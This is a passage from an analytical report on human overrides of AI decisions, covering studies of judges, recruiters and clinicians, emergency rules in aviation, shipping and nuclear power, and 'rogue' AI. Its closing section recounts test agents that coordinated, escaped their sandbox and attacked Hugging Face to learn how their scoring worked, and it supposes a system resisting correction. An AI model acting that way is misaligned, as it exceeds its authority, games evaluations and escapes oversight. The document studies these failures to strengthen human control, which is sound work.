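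### Recent studies of people at work

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the power to take over from an AI agent, not just to reject its advice. It took place in August 2024 and involved 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Of these, 302 were chosen at random to supervise an agent that answered standard enquiries, while the rest worked without it. Supervisors could take over a chat whenever they wanted. A monitoring program also handed them chats that were too hard for the agent or in which the customer had become annoyed.

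The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision. The table compares them with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers returning with the same problem | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, by choice | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| Supervisor, after a problem too hard for the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
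| Supervisor, after the customer became annoyed | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Agent alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Supervisors who stepped in early did better than those who arrived after the customer had lost patience. Some of that difference may be because supervisors picked the chats they could rescue. The experiment suggests that early takeovers work better than late ones, but it had no group in which the agent worked without a supervisor, so it doesn't show whether takeovers are better than leaving the agent alone.

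A trial in child protection is more favourable to human discretion. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children in an American county where teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that a child would later go into foster care, but they were free to ignore it. They consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams had no score.

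The law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it would have done, using assumptions that favoured it. The social workers who had the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could have been chance. Forcing the teams to investigate the highest-scoring families would also have brought little benefit. The teams knew what the caller had just reported, which the score left out because it used only the family's history.

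In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its advice in 104 of those (20.8%). Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the advice and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. The AI was not necessarily right in the other 68.3% of rejections, since both it and the clinician may have been wrong on a difficult image.

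Research on lending offers less evidence about the results of overrides. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a lender reviewing a model's uncertain predictions may reject people the model would have accepted, which could harm protected groups. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), which describes credit scoring in Kenya, reports that staff relied on their own experience when models performed worse than promised. Neither work shows whether overrides reduced the number of bad loans.

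### Earlier evidence from hiring, bail and child protection

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is the best-known study of managers who overrule a hiring test. It covers 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The test marked applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired, such as a yellow over a green. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive, though only some of the firms supplied output data.

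The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who had ignored the test. Managers also chose how often to make exceptions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, rightly warns against concluding from such studies that less discretion is always better.

Stronger evidence comes from a study of bail judges, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers a large American city where an algorithm advises judges whether to release defendants before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. Their overrides increased by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm and the rest did better.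 Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also reports that judges override often and that a minority outperform the algorithm.

People can make better decisions than an algorithm when its data is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to decide which reports of child abuse to pass on for investigation. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the information about families' histories. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the workers could see the correct records in other systems and took them into account. They could correct the score only because they had those records and were allowed to disagree with it.

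### When nobody sees what the rejected option would have done

When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, the override log can record the override but not whether that person would have come back to court. Similarly, an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Five of those 70 are later rearrested, as are three of the ten whom only the judge would release, so the judge's rearrest rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. The algorithm would have released ten people whom the judge detained. Its rate would be 5 in 80, or about 6%, if none of those ten would have been rearrested, and 15 in 80, or about 19%, if all of them would have been. Because they were detained, we can't tell from the log alone whether the judge or the algorithm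 did better.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges more or less at random. Different judges therefore see similar groups of defendants, and the most lenient judges release many defendants of the kind that stricter judges detain, so their results can be used for the estimate. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for releasing more people. Without the rota, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what was assumed about the missing outcomes.

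Other studies avoid the problem by using old cases with known answers, as the ear study did, or limit it by calculating a best case for the algorithm, as Grimon and Mills did. A company could also let a random sample of vetoed decisions go ahead where mistakes do little harm, as with a $30 refund but not the dismissal of 40 people. If it approved one in ten of the refunds that its staff had blocked, it would soon learn whether the blocked customers were cheating.

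*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends logging the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A company that logs only the final decision cannot tell whether an officer agreed with the AI from the start or gave up a different decision to follow it.

### Why some overrides help and others do harm

Useful overrides often depend on private information, which is information a person has and the AI lacks. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a low override rate doesn't indicate skill. Private information can also mislead. After someone on release was accused of a serious violent crime, the worse judges detained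 more low-risk defendants unconnected to the crime.

People may also fail to override when they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, probably a much higher error rate than a working product would have, so the experiment doesn't show how often bad advice misleads radiologists in hospitals.

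A better AI system may make its supervisors less attentive, an effect researchers call "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a stronger one.

Seeing an algorithm make a mistake sometimes makes people too wary of it, but not always. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites influential studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, but also work in which people kept preferring a computer's answers despite its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians used an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a medicine. The physicians saw the results of each treatment, yet struggled to learn that the sorting was wrong. The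 call workers in Allegheny County could detect errors more easily because they could check the correct records instead of inferring the error from a series of results.

None of these studies isolates the effect of fatigue. The closest evidence is from Alibaba, where supervisors replied more slowly and offered fewer solutions when the program transferred an annoyed customer to them. Wang and colleagues think the supervisors gave up on chats that seemed unlikely to succeed. They also warn that staff who only handled failed chats might become emotionally exhausted.

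Incentives can discourage overrides even when people notice a mistake. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation to be lenient made bail judges 30–40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. An officer who vetoes an AI decision loses that protection from blame. Pay may have had a similar effect at Alibaba. A quality bonus applied to the enquiries that people always handled themselves, while pay for the kind the AI agent handled depended on the number of chats.

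### The competence argument against a veto

The case for removing the veto runs as follows:

1. The AI system decides better on average than the people who could veto its decisions.
2. Their vetoes lower the average quality of decisions.
3. So the company should remove the veto.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because overruling a system can be worthwhile even if the system rarely errs, as the example of the supplier's large deposit showed. The evidence for the second claim is strong for most bail judges but lacking for the child protection teams.

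Where the evidence supports the second claim, a company could take the veto away from only the people who use it badly. To identify them, it would need a long record of each person's overrides, because in the bail study the judges who overrode well had similar backgrounds and experience to those who overrode badly (though fewer of the good ones had worked in law enforcement). It is practical to build such a record for staff who review refunds all day, but not for an officer who vetoes a few orders a year.

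Even if both claims are true, the conclusion may be wrong because an average can leave out rare disasters. Suppose one AI decision in 10,000 would bankrupt the company. A study of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, in which event its results would include the cost of vetoes but not their greatest possible benefit, preventing bankruptcy. The break-even calculation for a single order can include a large loss, but only if someone has a reasonable estimate of how likely it is. A bankrupt company also has no later profits to offset the loss.

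Defenders of the veto still have to explain why people would catch the disaster. If someone's routine overrides are no better than random, it isn't obvious that they would spot a decision that would ruin the company. The child protection trial gives the defenders limited support, since fewer children suffered the most severe harm when the teams had the score. But the trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it doesn't show whether adding human judgment improves on an algorithm alone, which is the evidence the defenders need.

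Errors with a common cause are a better reason to keep a veto. Suppose a purchasing system places 1,000 orders a year and gets 5% of them wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the company has about 50 bad orders a year and can plan for them. If the system works perfectly for 19 years and then misreads every price in the 20th, its average error rate is the same, but that year could bankrupt the company. A person who notices the problem on the third order and can stop the system prevents the other 997 errors.

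A person with the right to override an AI system can improve its decisions only if they can see something the system does not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same blurred scan may make the same mistake. Similarly, an officer who knows a company's suppliers only through the system's summaries may repeat the system's mistakes about them.

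The competence argument is weakest when people disagree about what counts as a better decision. Angelova and colleagues could rank judges because the city's bail law gave judges one aim, releasing most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. They say the method works less well for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. In Virginia, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), following a risk tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, but judges often departed from it. Whether those departures made sentencing worse depends partly on whether youth should lengthen or shorten a sentence.

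Businesses face the same difficulty. At Alibaba, the agent finished its own chats in about a third of the usual time. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, but they gave much lower ratings. A manager who wants to cut costs would leave the agent alone, while one who wants customers to like the company might intervene more. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly argues that predicting more accurately who will repay a loan does not settle how a bank should distribute credit.

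Vetoes can still do harm. *Ghosting the Machine* also describes a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges ignored a tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Despite the reform, racial gaps grew and the number of releases did not rise overall. Vetoes can also cause rare disasters, for instance if an officer blocks the renewal of a factory's fire insurance because the premium looks too high. The possibility of ruin is therefore a reason to examine large decisions carefully, whether or not the reviewer wants to veto them.

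A company can also give people and AI systems different work. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 update that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, though they call this analysis exploratory. The frame maker could leave the comparison of bids entirely to the system and have an officer judge only whether the winning supplier is likely to survive. The officer would then have time to phone the supplier's customers.

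### How much this says about company strategy

Bail suits this kind of research because courts decide thousands of similar cases, the law sets a clear aim, and the results are known within months. Decisions about refunds, shift planning and screening job applicants resemble bail decisions in many ways. Choosing a supplier resembles them less because the company makes fewer such choices and may wait years for a result.

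Strategic decisions are very different from bail decisions. If the frame maker's AI system proposes switching from steel to carbon fibre, the company will make that choice once, and its competitors will react. Five years later, nobody will know how much it would have earned by staying with steel. None of the studies above tested human vetoes over decisions of this kind, so they cannot show that directors should defer to an AI system on strategy or that directors are good at strategy themselves.

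Some of the same weaknesses probably affect boards. A director who has just watched a rival's carbon-fibre factory fail may overreact, as the worse judges did after an alarming case. Another may follow the system to avoid blame, as directors sitting with SKAI might. The board could guard against both by having each director write down a preference and the reasons for it before seeing the system's proposal. The notes would show whether the directors had any information the system lacked, though not what the rejected strategy would have earned.

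## Whether an emergency can justify suspending the human veto

The judges, recruiters and social workers in these studies usually had time to consider a case. In an emergency, the delay while a person looks for a mistake may do more damage than the mistake would. A company might therefore want its AI system to act without waiting for anyone, even if people can normally veto its decisions.

### What counts as an emergency

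An emergency is a situation in which serious harm is near, delay adds to the harm, and normal approval would take too long to prevent it. If a flood closes the main steel mill at two in the morning and other buyers will take the last tubing by four, delay adds to the harm. But if the frame maker's chief operating officer would answer the phone at 2:05, the company can get approval in time and has no emergency. The harm may not be serious either, unless weeks without tubing would threaten the company's survival. The 40 dismissals are even more clearly not an emergency, since the company loses little by waiting a day.

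People who propose suspending the veto may mean either that the AI system may act without prior approval or that nobody may interfere once it has acted, which also rules out reversing the action or stopping the system. An argument for the first does not justify the second. A fire sprinkler, for example, starts without the caretaker's approval, but the caretaker may still turn off the water if there is no fire.

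### The cost of ten minutes

Suppose thieves are emptying customers' accounts at a payments company. Its AI system identifies the accounts the thieves seem to control and proposes freezing them. A person needs ten minutes to review the list, and the thieves take $50,000 a minute, so they would take $500,000 during the review.

In 2% of such cases the system picks the wrong accounts to freeze, perhaps those of large shops, and the error costs the company $20 million. That averages $400,000 across all cases. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors, which saves an average of $280,000 per case. Review costs $220,000 more than it saves, so the company should not make the system wait. This calculation also overstates the value of review, because it leaves out the times reviewers would block a correct freeze.

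The answer depends on figures that nobody knows exactly. Human review would be worthwhile if it took less than 5.6 minutes, if the system erred in more than about 3.6% of cases, or if the thieves were taking less than $28,000 a minute. The AI system that proposes the freeze may well also supply the estimate of the losses.

A power to stop the action later can pass the test that prior approval fails. Suppose the system freezes the accounts at once and people review the list during the next ten minutes. If they lift a mistaken freeze, they save perhaps $15 million of the $20 million, because some shops have already lost sales. That makes the power worth $210,000 on average, without delaying the freeze. Reviewers may also lift a correct freeze by mistake and let the thieves take another $500,000. On these figures, the power is worth having unless they do so in more than about 43% of the cases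 where the system was right.

Being able to stop the system later is worth much less if its action is hard to undo. If the system responded by moving the company's reserves to another bank and chose the wrong one, a reviewer who noticed ten minutes later could do little. Acting at once would still be cheaper on average, but a company that a $20 million loss would bankrupt might sensibly wait for the review, which cuts the chance of that loss from 2% to 0.6%.

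### The collision over Überlingen

Airline pilots must obey the automatic instructions of their collision avoidance system almost without exception, in large part because of a crash over the German town of Überlingen on 1 July 2002. The system, known as TCAS or ACAS, exchanges signals with the same equipment in other aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other to descend.

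*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before a mid-air collision. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were both flying at about 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. Both aircraft kept descending and collided about 35 seconds after the two systems issued their instructions. All 71 people died.

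The controller had less information than the automatic systems did. He was working at two desks while his colleague rested, and nobody had told him that maintenance work had disabled the conflict warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him because the phone lines were down. The first controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. He also did not notice when the Boeing's crew reported their descent, 23 seconds after the warning in their cockpit. His order might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but it was fatal because the Boeing's crew were following an automatic instruction he knew nothing about.

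It would be unfair to blame the crash on disobedient pilots. The BFU found that the international and national rules and the manufacturer's manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and it listed this among the causes. Training guidance from 1997, later recirculated by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, did tell pilots to follow the collision system if a controller contradicted it. The copilot questioned the descent twice, but he had no official role on that flight and nobody took up his objection.

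### The rule on collision warnings today

The British version of Europe's current rule, the Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the collision avoidance system immediately, even against a controller's instruction. Pilots may refuse only if following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, as with an instruction to descend towards a mountain.

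Under ICAO's procedures, once a pilot reports a manoeuvre that the collision system ordered, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. This is a real example of the second claim, that people must leave an automatic decision alone. But the rule only works if the controller learns of the manoeuvre, and at Überlingen he did not. The BFU therefore recommended sending the collision system's warnings to controllers automatically.

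The rule is strict because one crew's choice affects the other aircraft. According to the CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, a crew that ignores an ACAS instruction restricts what the other aircraft's system can do, making that system less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no ACAS.

What pilots can see is a poor reason for them to disobey an instruction. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to do so. Half a minute before the Überlingen collision, the Tupolev's navigator said the other aircraft would pass beneath them.

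A company could justify a similar rule for an action that is more dangerous to interrupt than to finish. For example, if two warehouse robots are lowering a heavy load together because the floor is giving way, a worker who stops only one of them may tip the load onto a colleague. The payments company's freeze is different, because ending it early does not make another automatic system fail. The collision system also has a much narrower task than most company agents. It tells pilots to climb or descend, its manoeuvres usually end within a minute, and engineers have tested it on a great many simulated encounters.

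Outside such encounters, aviation law mostly widens a pilot's powers in an emergency. In American law, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot the final authority on operating the aircraft and, in an emergency that requires immediate action, allows the pilot to break the ordinary flight rules as far as the emergency demands. Under the FAA's *AIM* (2015), the American regulator's manual for pilots, a pilot who departs from a clearance in this way must tell air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain a new one. European pilots also keep the final responsibility. Under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, no rule relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision.

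### Masters and autonomous ships

The law of the sea protects a captain's emergency decisions from interference by the company. Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, forbids the owner, the operating company and anyone else to prevent or restrict a decision that the captain (the "master") considers, in their professional judgement, necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment (text reproduced on shipinspection.eu). A company whose navigation software rejected the captain's change of course in a storm would probably be in breach.

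Some masters hesitate to use this power because they fear repercussions, according to guidance from IGP&I, a group of shipping insurers. The guidance suggests that managers on shore promise them support in advance.

*New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, reports that member states adopted a code in May for cargo ships controlled by software or remote operators. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary, but a binding version should follow in 2032. The code requires every such ship to have a human master, who may work from a control centre on land if nobody is on board.

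Under the MASS Code, the IMO's code for autonomous ships, human operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship when an emergency alarm goes off and keep it until the emergency is over. This is the opposite of suspending the human veto in an emergency. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz adds that the navigation override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. He worries that a master may carry the responsibility without having the time, information or equipment to act on it.

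The code still lets the ship act first. If it gets into conditions it cannot handle safely, it should enter a "fallback state" that people chose and tested beforehand. It might slow down and hold its position when it loses contact with land. The ship needs no approval at that moment because people have already approved the manoeuvre for that kind of situation. The payments company could do the same by deciding in advance which accounts its system may freeze, for how long and after what signs of theft.

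The code does cut people off when someone may have hacked a control centre. A separate mechanism should then be able to shut down that centre's communications and control, and the ship waits in its fallback state until a secure centre or people at another control station take over. This suspends the power of whoever is at the first centre's controls, because nobody can be sure who that is. The payments company has a similar problem if a message from an officer's account orders the system to lift the freeze. The thieves may have stolen the officer's password, so the system should check with a second officer before acting. Both rules preserve human control but reserve it for authorised people.

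### Nuclear operators

American nuclear plants run under detailed licence conditions, which sometimes don't fit an accident. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed as a clarification of its rules, lets a plant depart from those conditions in an emergency. The departure must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no action within the licence that would obviously protect the public equally well. A newer set of rules for commercial plants repeats this test almost word for word in eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*.

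A person must still approve the departure before it happens. Section 50.54(y) requires that person to be at least a licensed senior operator. Senior operators work on every shift, so the plant does not have to wait for its head office or the NRC. In less urgent cases, the plant can ask the NRC, under a separate procedure, not to enforce a condition for a while.

A company may gain more from speeding up human approval than from abolishing it. If the payments company kept a trained duty manager on hand who could review the list in five minutes, waiting would cost $250,000. The review would still be worth $280,000 if the manager caught as many errors as the slower reviewers do. The manager's salary might well use up the $30,000 difference, but prior approval would no longer be obviously wasteful.

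The newer nuclear rules also let an automatic system act without asking an operator in some cases. When a plant adjusts its output to the needs of the electricity grid, the system may refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. Only a licensed person may approve a departure from the plant's limits. Companies could similarly let an AI agent act alone to keep the business within limits set beforehand, such as by holding a payment, but require human approval for actions that go beyond them, such as borrowing money or selling a factory.

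The Three Mile Island accident is the best argument from nuclear power against letting operators interfere with automatic safety systems. Pumps automatically sent emergency cooling water to the reactor, but the operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut the flow. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Engineering standards for American plants require a protective action, once started, to run to completion, and require deliberate operator action to return the system to normal afterwards. As with the robots lowering their load, engineers have worked out beforehand that finishing the sequence is safer than leaving it half done.

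### Delaware's emergency bylaws

Corporate law also has emergency rules, but they deal with boards that cannot meet. Section 110 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a board adopt emergency bylaws, which apply during an attack on the United States or on a place where the company does business, a nuclear disaster, a catastrophe such as an epidemic, or a similar emergency. They may let whichever directors attend a meeting decide for the whole board, and may fill empty seats from a list of people approved beforehand. Shareholders can change or repeal the bylaws, which stop applying when the emergency ends.

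Most business emergencies would probably not qualify. The theft of money from accounts at one payments company is a crisis, but it has little in common with a war or an epidemic. The flood that closed the steel mill might count as a catastrophe if it also struck the frame maker's own town. If it only made tubing scarce, a court would probably treat it as an ordinary supply problem.

Under Section 110(d), officers, directors and employees who act in accordance with the emergency bylaws are liable only for wilful misconduct. The protection does not extend to a contractor who carries out the AI system's decision, to the software's supplier, or to an officer who takes a sensible action the bylaws do not provide for. Because the section is part of the corporation statute, it would not cover Delaware's proposed AI-managed companies either.

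No court appears to have decided whether emergency bylaws could make an AI system's decisions binding. These bylaws may contain any provision that is "practical and necessary for the circumstances of the emergency", even if other parts of the corporation statute differ. If an attack had cut off every director, it might well be necessary to let the system pay staff and suppliers without approval. It is much harder to see why the company would need to forbid the directors to change those payments once they could be reached again. The statute's detailed provisions on emergency bylaws are all designed to put people back in charge quickly.

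### The argument for suspending the veto

The full argument, covering both claims, runs as follows:

1. In an emergency, delay causes serious harm.
2. Human approval causes delay.
3. The AI system decides at least as well as the people who would review its decision.
4. People who interfere after the system has acted do more harm than good.
5. So, in an emergency, the company should let the system act without approval and forbid people to interfere.

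The first premise is true by definition, so the dispute will usually be about whether the company faces an emergency. The second is true only when approval must be given at the moment of action. A company can avoid much of the delay by approving certain responses in advance, as the shipping code does, or by keeping someone with authority on duty, as nuclear plants do.

The case for acting without approval doesn't need the third premise. The reviewers at the payments company catch 70% of the system's errors, but waiting for them still costs too much. The premise matters more for the ban on interfering, and there it is doubtful, because an AI system's record comes mostly from ordinary days, while an emergency is likely to be something it has rarely handled. If its error rate rose from 2% to 4% during a new kind of attack, even the ten-minute review would be worth $560,000, enough to cover its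 cost.

Überlingen and Three Mile Island both support the fourth premise. In each case, people interfered with a correct automatic response, and they had worse information than the system did. But the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, are counterexamples. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it the wrong angle of attack, and 346 people died after the crews failed to regain control. A rule against interfering would have been disastrous there. The premise therefore holds for some rehearsed actions but not as a general rule about emergencies.

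Its defenders could reply that frightened people make bad choices and will press a stop button too quickly. That risk is real, but a company can reduce it by practising emergencies and requiring two people to agree before they lift a freeze. A complete ban would make sense only if people intervened wrongly so often that the harm outweighed the benefit of their good interventions. At the payments company, they would have to intervene wrongly in more than four of every ten correct freezes.

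European law may also prevent companies from banning human overrides during an emergency. Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains no exception for emergencies. Once its duties apply, a company using a high-risk system could hardly disable the overseers' stop control when they were most likely to need it. Letting the agent act before a human approves is easier to reconcile with the article, which does not require human approval of every decision.

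### Who declares the emergency and when it ends

The collision system on an aircraft can treat a situation as an emergency without a person confirming that the other aircraft is too close. But engineers and regulators set the distances and times that trigger it, and the system cannot change them. The payments company could likewise set a trigger in advance, letting the system act at once when a separate monitoring program counts, say, 500 unusual withdrawals in a minute.

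It would be much riskier to let an AI system judge from case to case whether its own decision was urgent. Suppose the company trains the system to recover as much stolen money as possible. Freezes that the system labels urgent go through, while reviewers block some of the others, so the training may teach it to apply the label more and more often. The system needs no intention to deceive anyone for this to happen. It should therefore be able to raise an alarm and take steps that people have already approved, but any suspension of human powers should depend on a person or on a measurement the system does not control. (An emergency that the AI system itself has caused raises the separate question of rogue AI.)

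Having outsiders declare the emergency prevents abuse but takes time. Nuclear plants may also depart from their licences in a national security emergency, but under the eCFR text a plant cannot declare one itself. That requires an act of Congress or a government order or directive. A company with ten minutes to act cannot wait for that, so its best option is probably to let a duty manager outside the team that runs the AI system declare the emergency.

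The end of the emergency matters as much as its start. Two aircraft are plainly out of danger once they have passed each other, but thefts may fade slowly and leave the company unsure for days. The suspension of the veto should last no longer than the review would have taken. At the payments company, the agent acted without approval because reviewers needed ten minutes. After those ten minutes, the reviewers can decide whether the freeze continues, and the agent should get their approval before any further freeze unless a person extends the suspension.

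Afterwards, someone has to check whether the emergency was real. Under § 91.3, American pilots who break a rule in an emergency must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. A nuclear plant has to notify the NRC within an hour of departing from its technical specifications. Under the shipping code, operators should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. The payments company should find out whether a manager could have answered sooner and how fast the thieves were really taking money, because the system should have waited if the rate was $20,000 a minute.

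A company should study failed attempts to intervene. Da Luz recommends testing autonomous ships with attempted overrides under time pressure, because people may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from routine voyages. A company can run the same test by staging a false alarm during a quiet period.

### What an officer risks by interfering or standing aside

An officer's ordinary duties continue in an emergency, though a court will take the lack of time into account. In *Van Gorkom*, the court held it against the directors that they had rushed the sale "without the exigency of a crisis or emergency". An officer with four minutes to decide on a freeze can't commission a report, but looking at the list and phoning one of the shops on it may be enough.

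Suppose the chief operating officer of the payments company lifts a freeze that turns out to have been correct, and the thieves take another $500,000. As with the tubing order, the business judgment rule would probably protect the officer unless the board had forbidden officers to interfere. An officer who broke such a ban could argue that the board hadn't foreseen the case, but that argument is weak if the board wrote the ban for thefts like this one.

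An officer who leaves a mistaken freeze in place faces less legal risk, because following the board's rule is normally a good defence unless the officer knows of the error and keeps quiet. The defence fails when lives are at stake. If an AI system responded to a factory fire by locking workers inside, an officer in charge of safety there could not rely on a board resolution against interfering. The officer might be personally liable to the victims and could be prosecuted.

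When emergency bylaws apply, Section 110 makes it even safer for officers not to intervene. If the bylaws tell officers to let the AI system act, those who obey are liable only for wilful misconduct, while those who interfere are subject to the ordinary liability rules. A careful officer would then let a doubtful decision go through. The board can prevent this by writing bylaws that expressly allow named officers to stop the system. An officer who used that power would be acting in accordance with the bylaws and would have the same protection.

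Most business emergencies will fall outside § 110, so the company needs to cover them with its own promise. It could borrow from SOLAS and promise not to punish an officer who stops an AI system in the honest belief that people are in danger. For purely financial emergencies, it might add conditions, such as calling the duty manager first. It should give the promise in writing before an emergency happens, because an officer with four minutes to act will not stop to consult a lawyer.

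## Whether suspected rogue behaviour justifies a special override rule

A company that lets an AI system act alone in an emergency assumes that the system is still doing its job. That assumption fails if the payments company's system keeps freezing accounts after an officer has told it to stop. Most people would call that system rogue, and a company could write a rule that AI decisions bind everyone unless the AI is rogue. The rule is useful only if people agree on what "rogue" means and can recognise rogue behaviour in time.

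### Four things called rogue

People use "rogue" for at least four different events. The examples in the table come from the frame maker, whose purchasing system may spend up to $100,000 on an order.

| Event | Example | Who might recognise it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The system drops a digit when it reads some prices, so expensive bids look cheap | An engineer, or a buyer who knows the market |
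| Mistaken but authorised decision | It pays an $80,000 deposit to a supplier that fails in March | Often nobody until March |
| Act outside authorised scope | It orders tubing for $250,000 | Anyone who sees the order and knows the limit |
| Resistance to correction | An officer tells it to stop ordering, and it places orders through another department's account | The officer, if they check |

Under the definition used so far, an AI is rogue if it acts outside its authorised scope or resists correction. A malfunction qualifies only if it leads to such behaviour, for instance if the system misreads a $250,000 bid as $25,000 and accepts it, exceeding its spending limit. A bad choice of supplier within that limit doesn't qualify, however much it costs.

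A legal exception can cover an AI agent that acts outside its scope or resists correction, because people can check the relevant facts, such as its spending limit or when an instruction was given. An exception for malfunctions would be harder to apply, since an officer would have to find out why the system chose a bid before blocking it. An exception for mistaken decisions would remove almost all of the rule's effect, because nearly everyone who objects to a decision thinks it is a mistake.

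The limits of a system's authority can also be vague. An instruction to find the most reliable supplier doesn't settle whether the system may question a rival's staff. According to OpenAI, developers often want agents to find unexpected shortcuts, which makes it hard, even in training, to distinguish a clever solution from cheating.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test's automatic scoring worked.

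The agents' attack was plainly outside their scope, and they often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Anyone reading that reasoning at the time could have recognised the problem, but OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of agents doing coding work inside the company.

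OpenAI's two reports give the following account of who noticed what.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and traced it to a test | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
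| 5 July | Responders investigated an outage and found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announced the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff, after another alert | They stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
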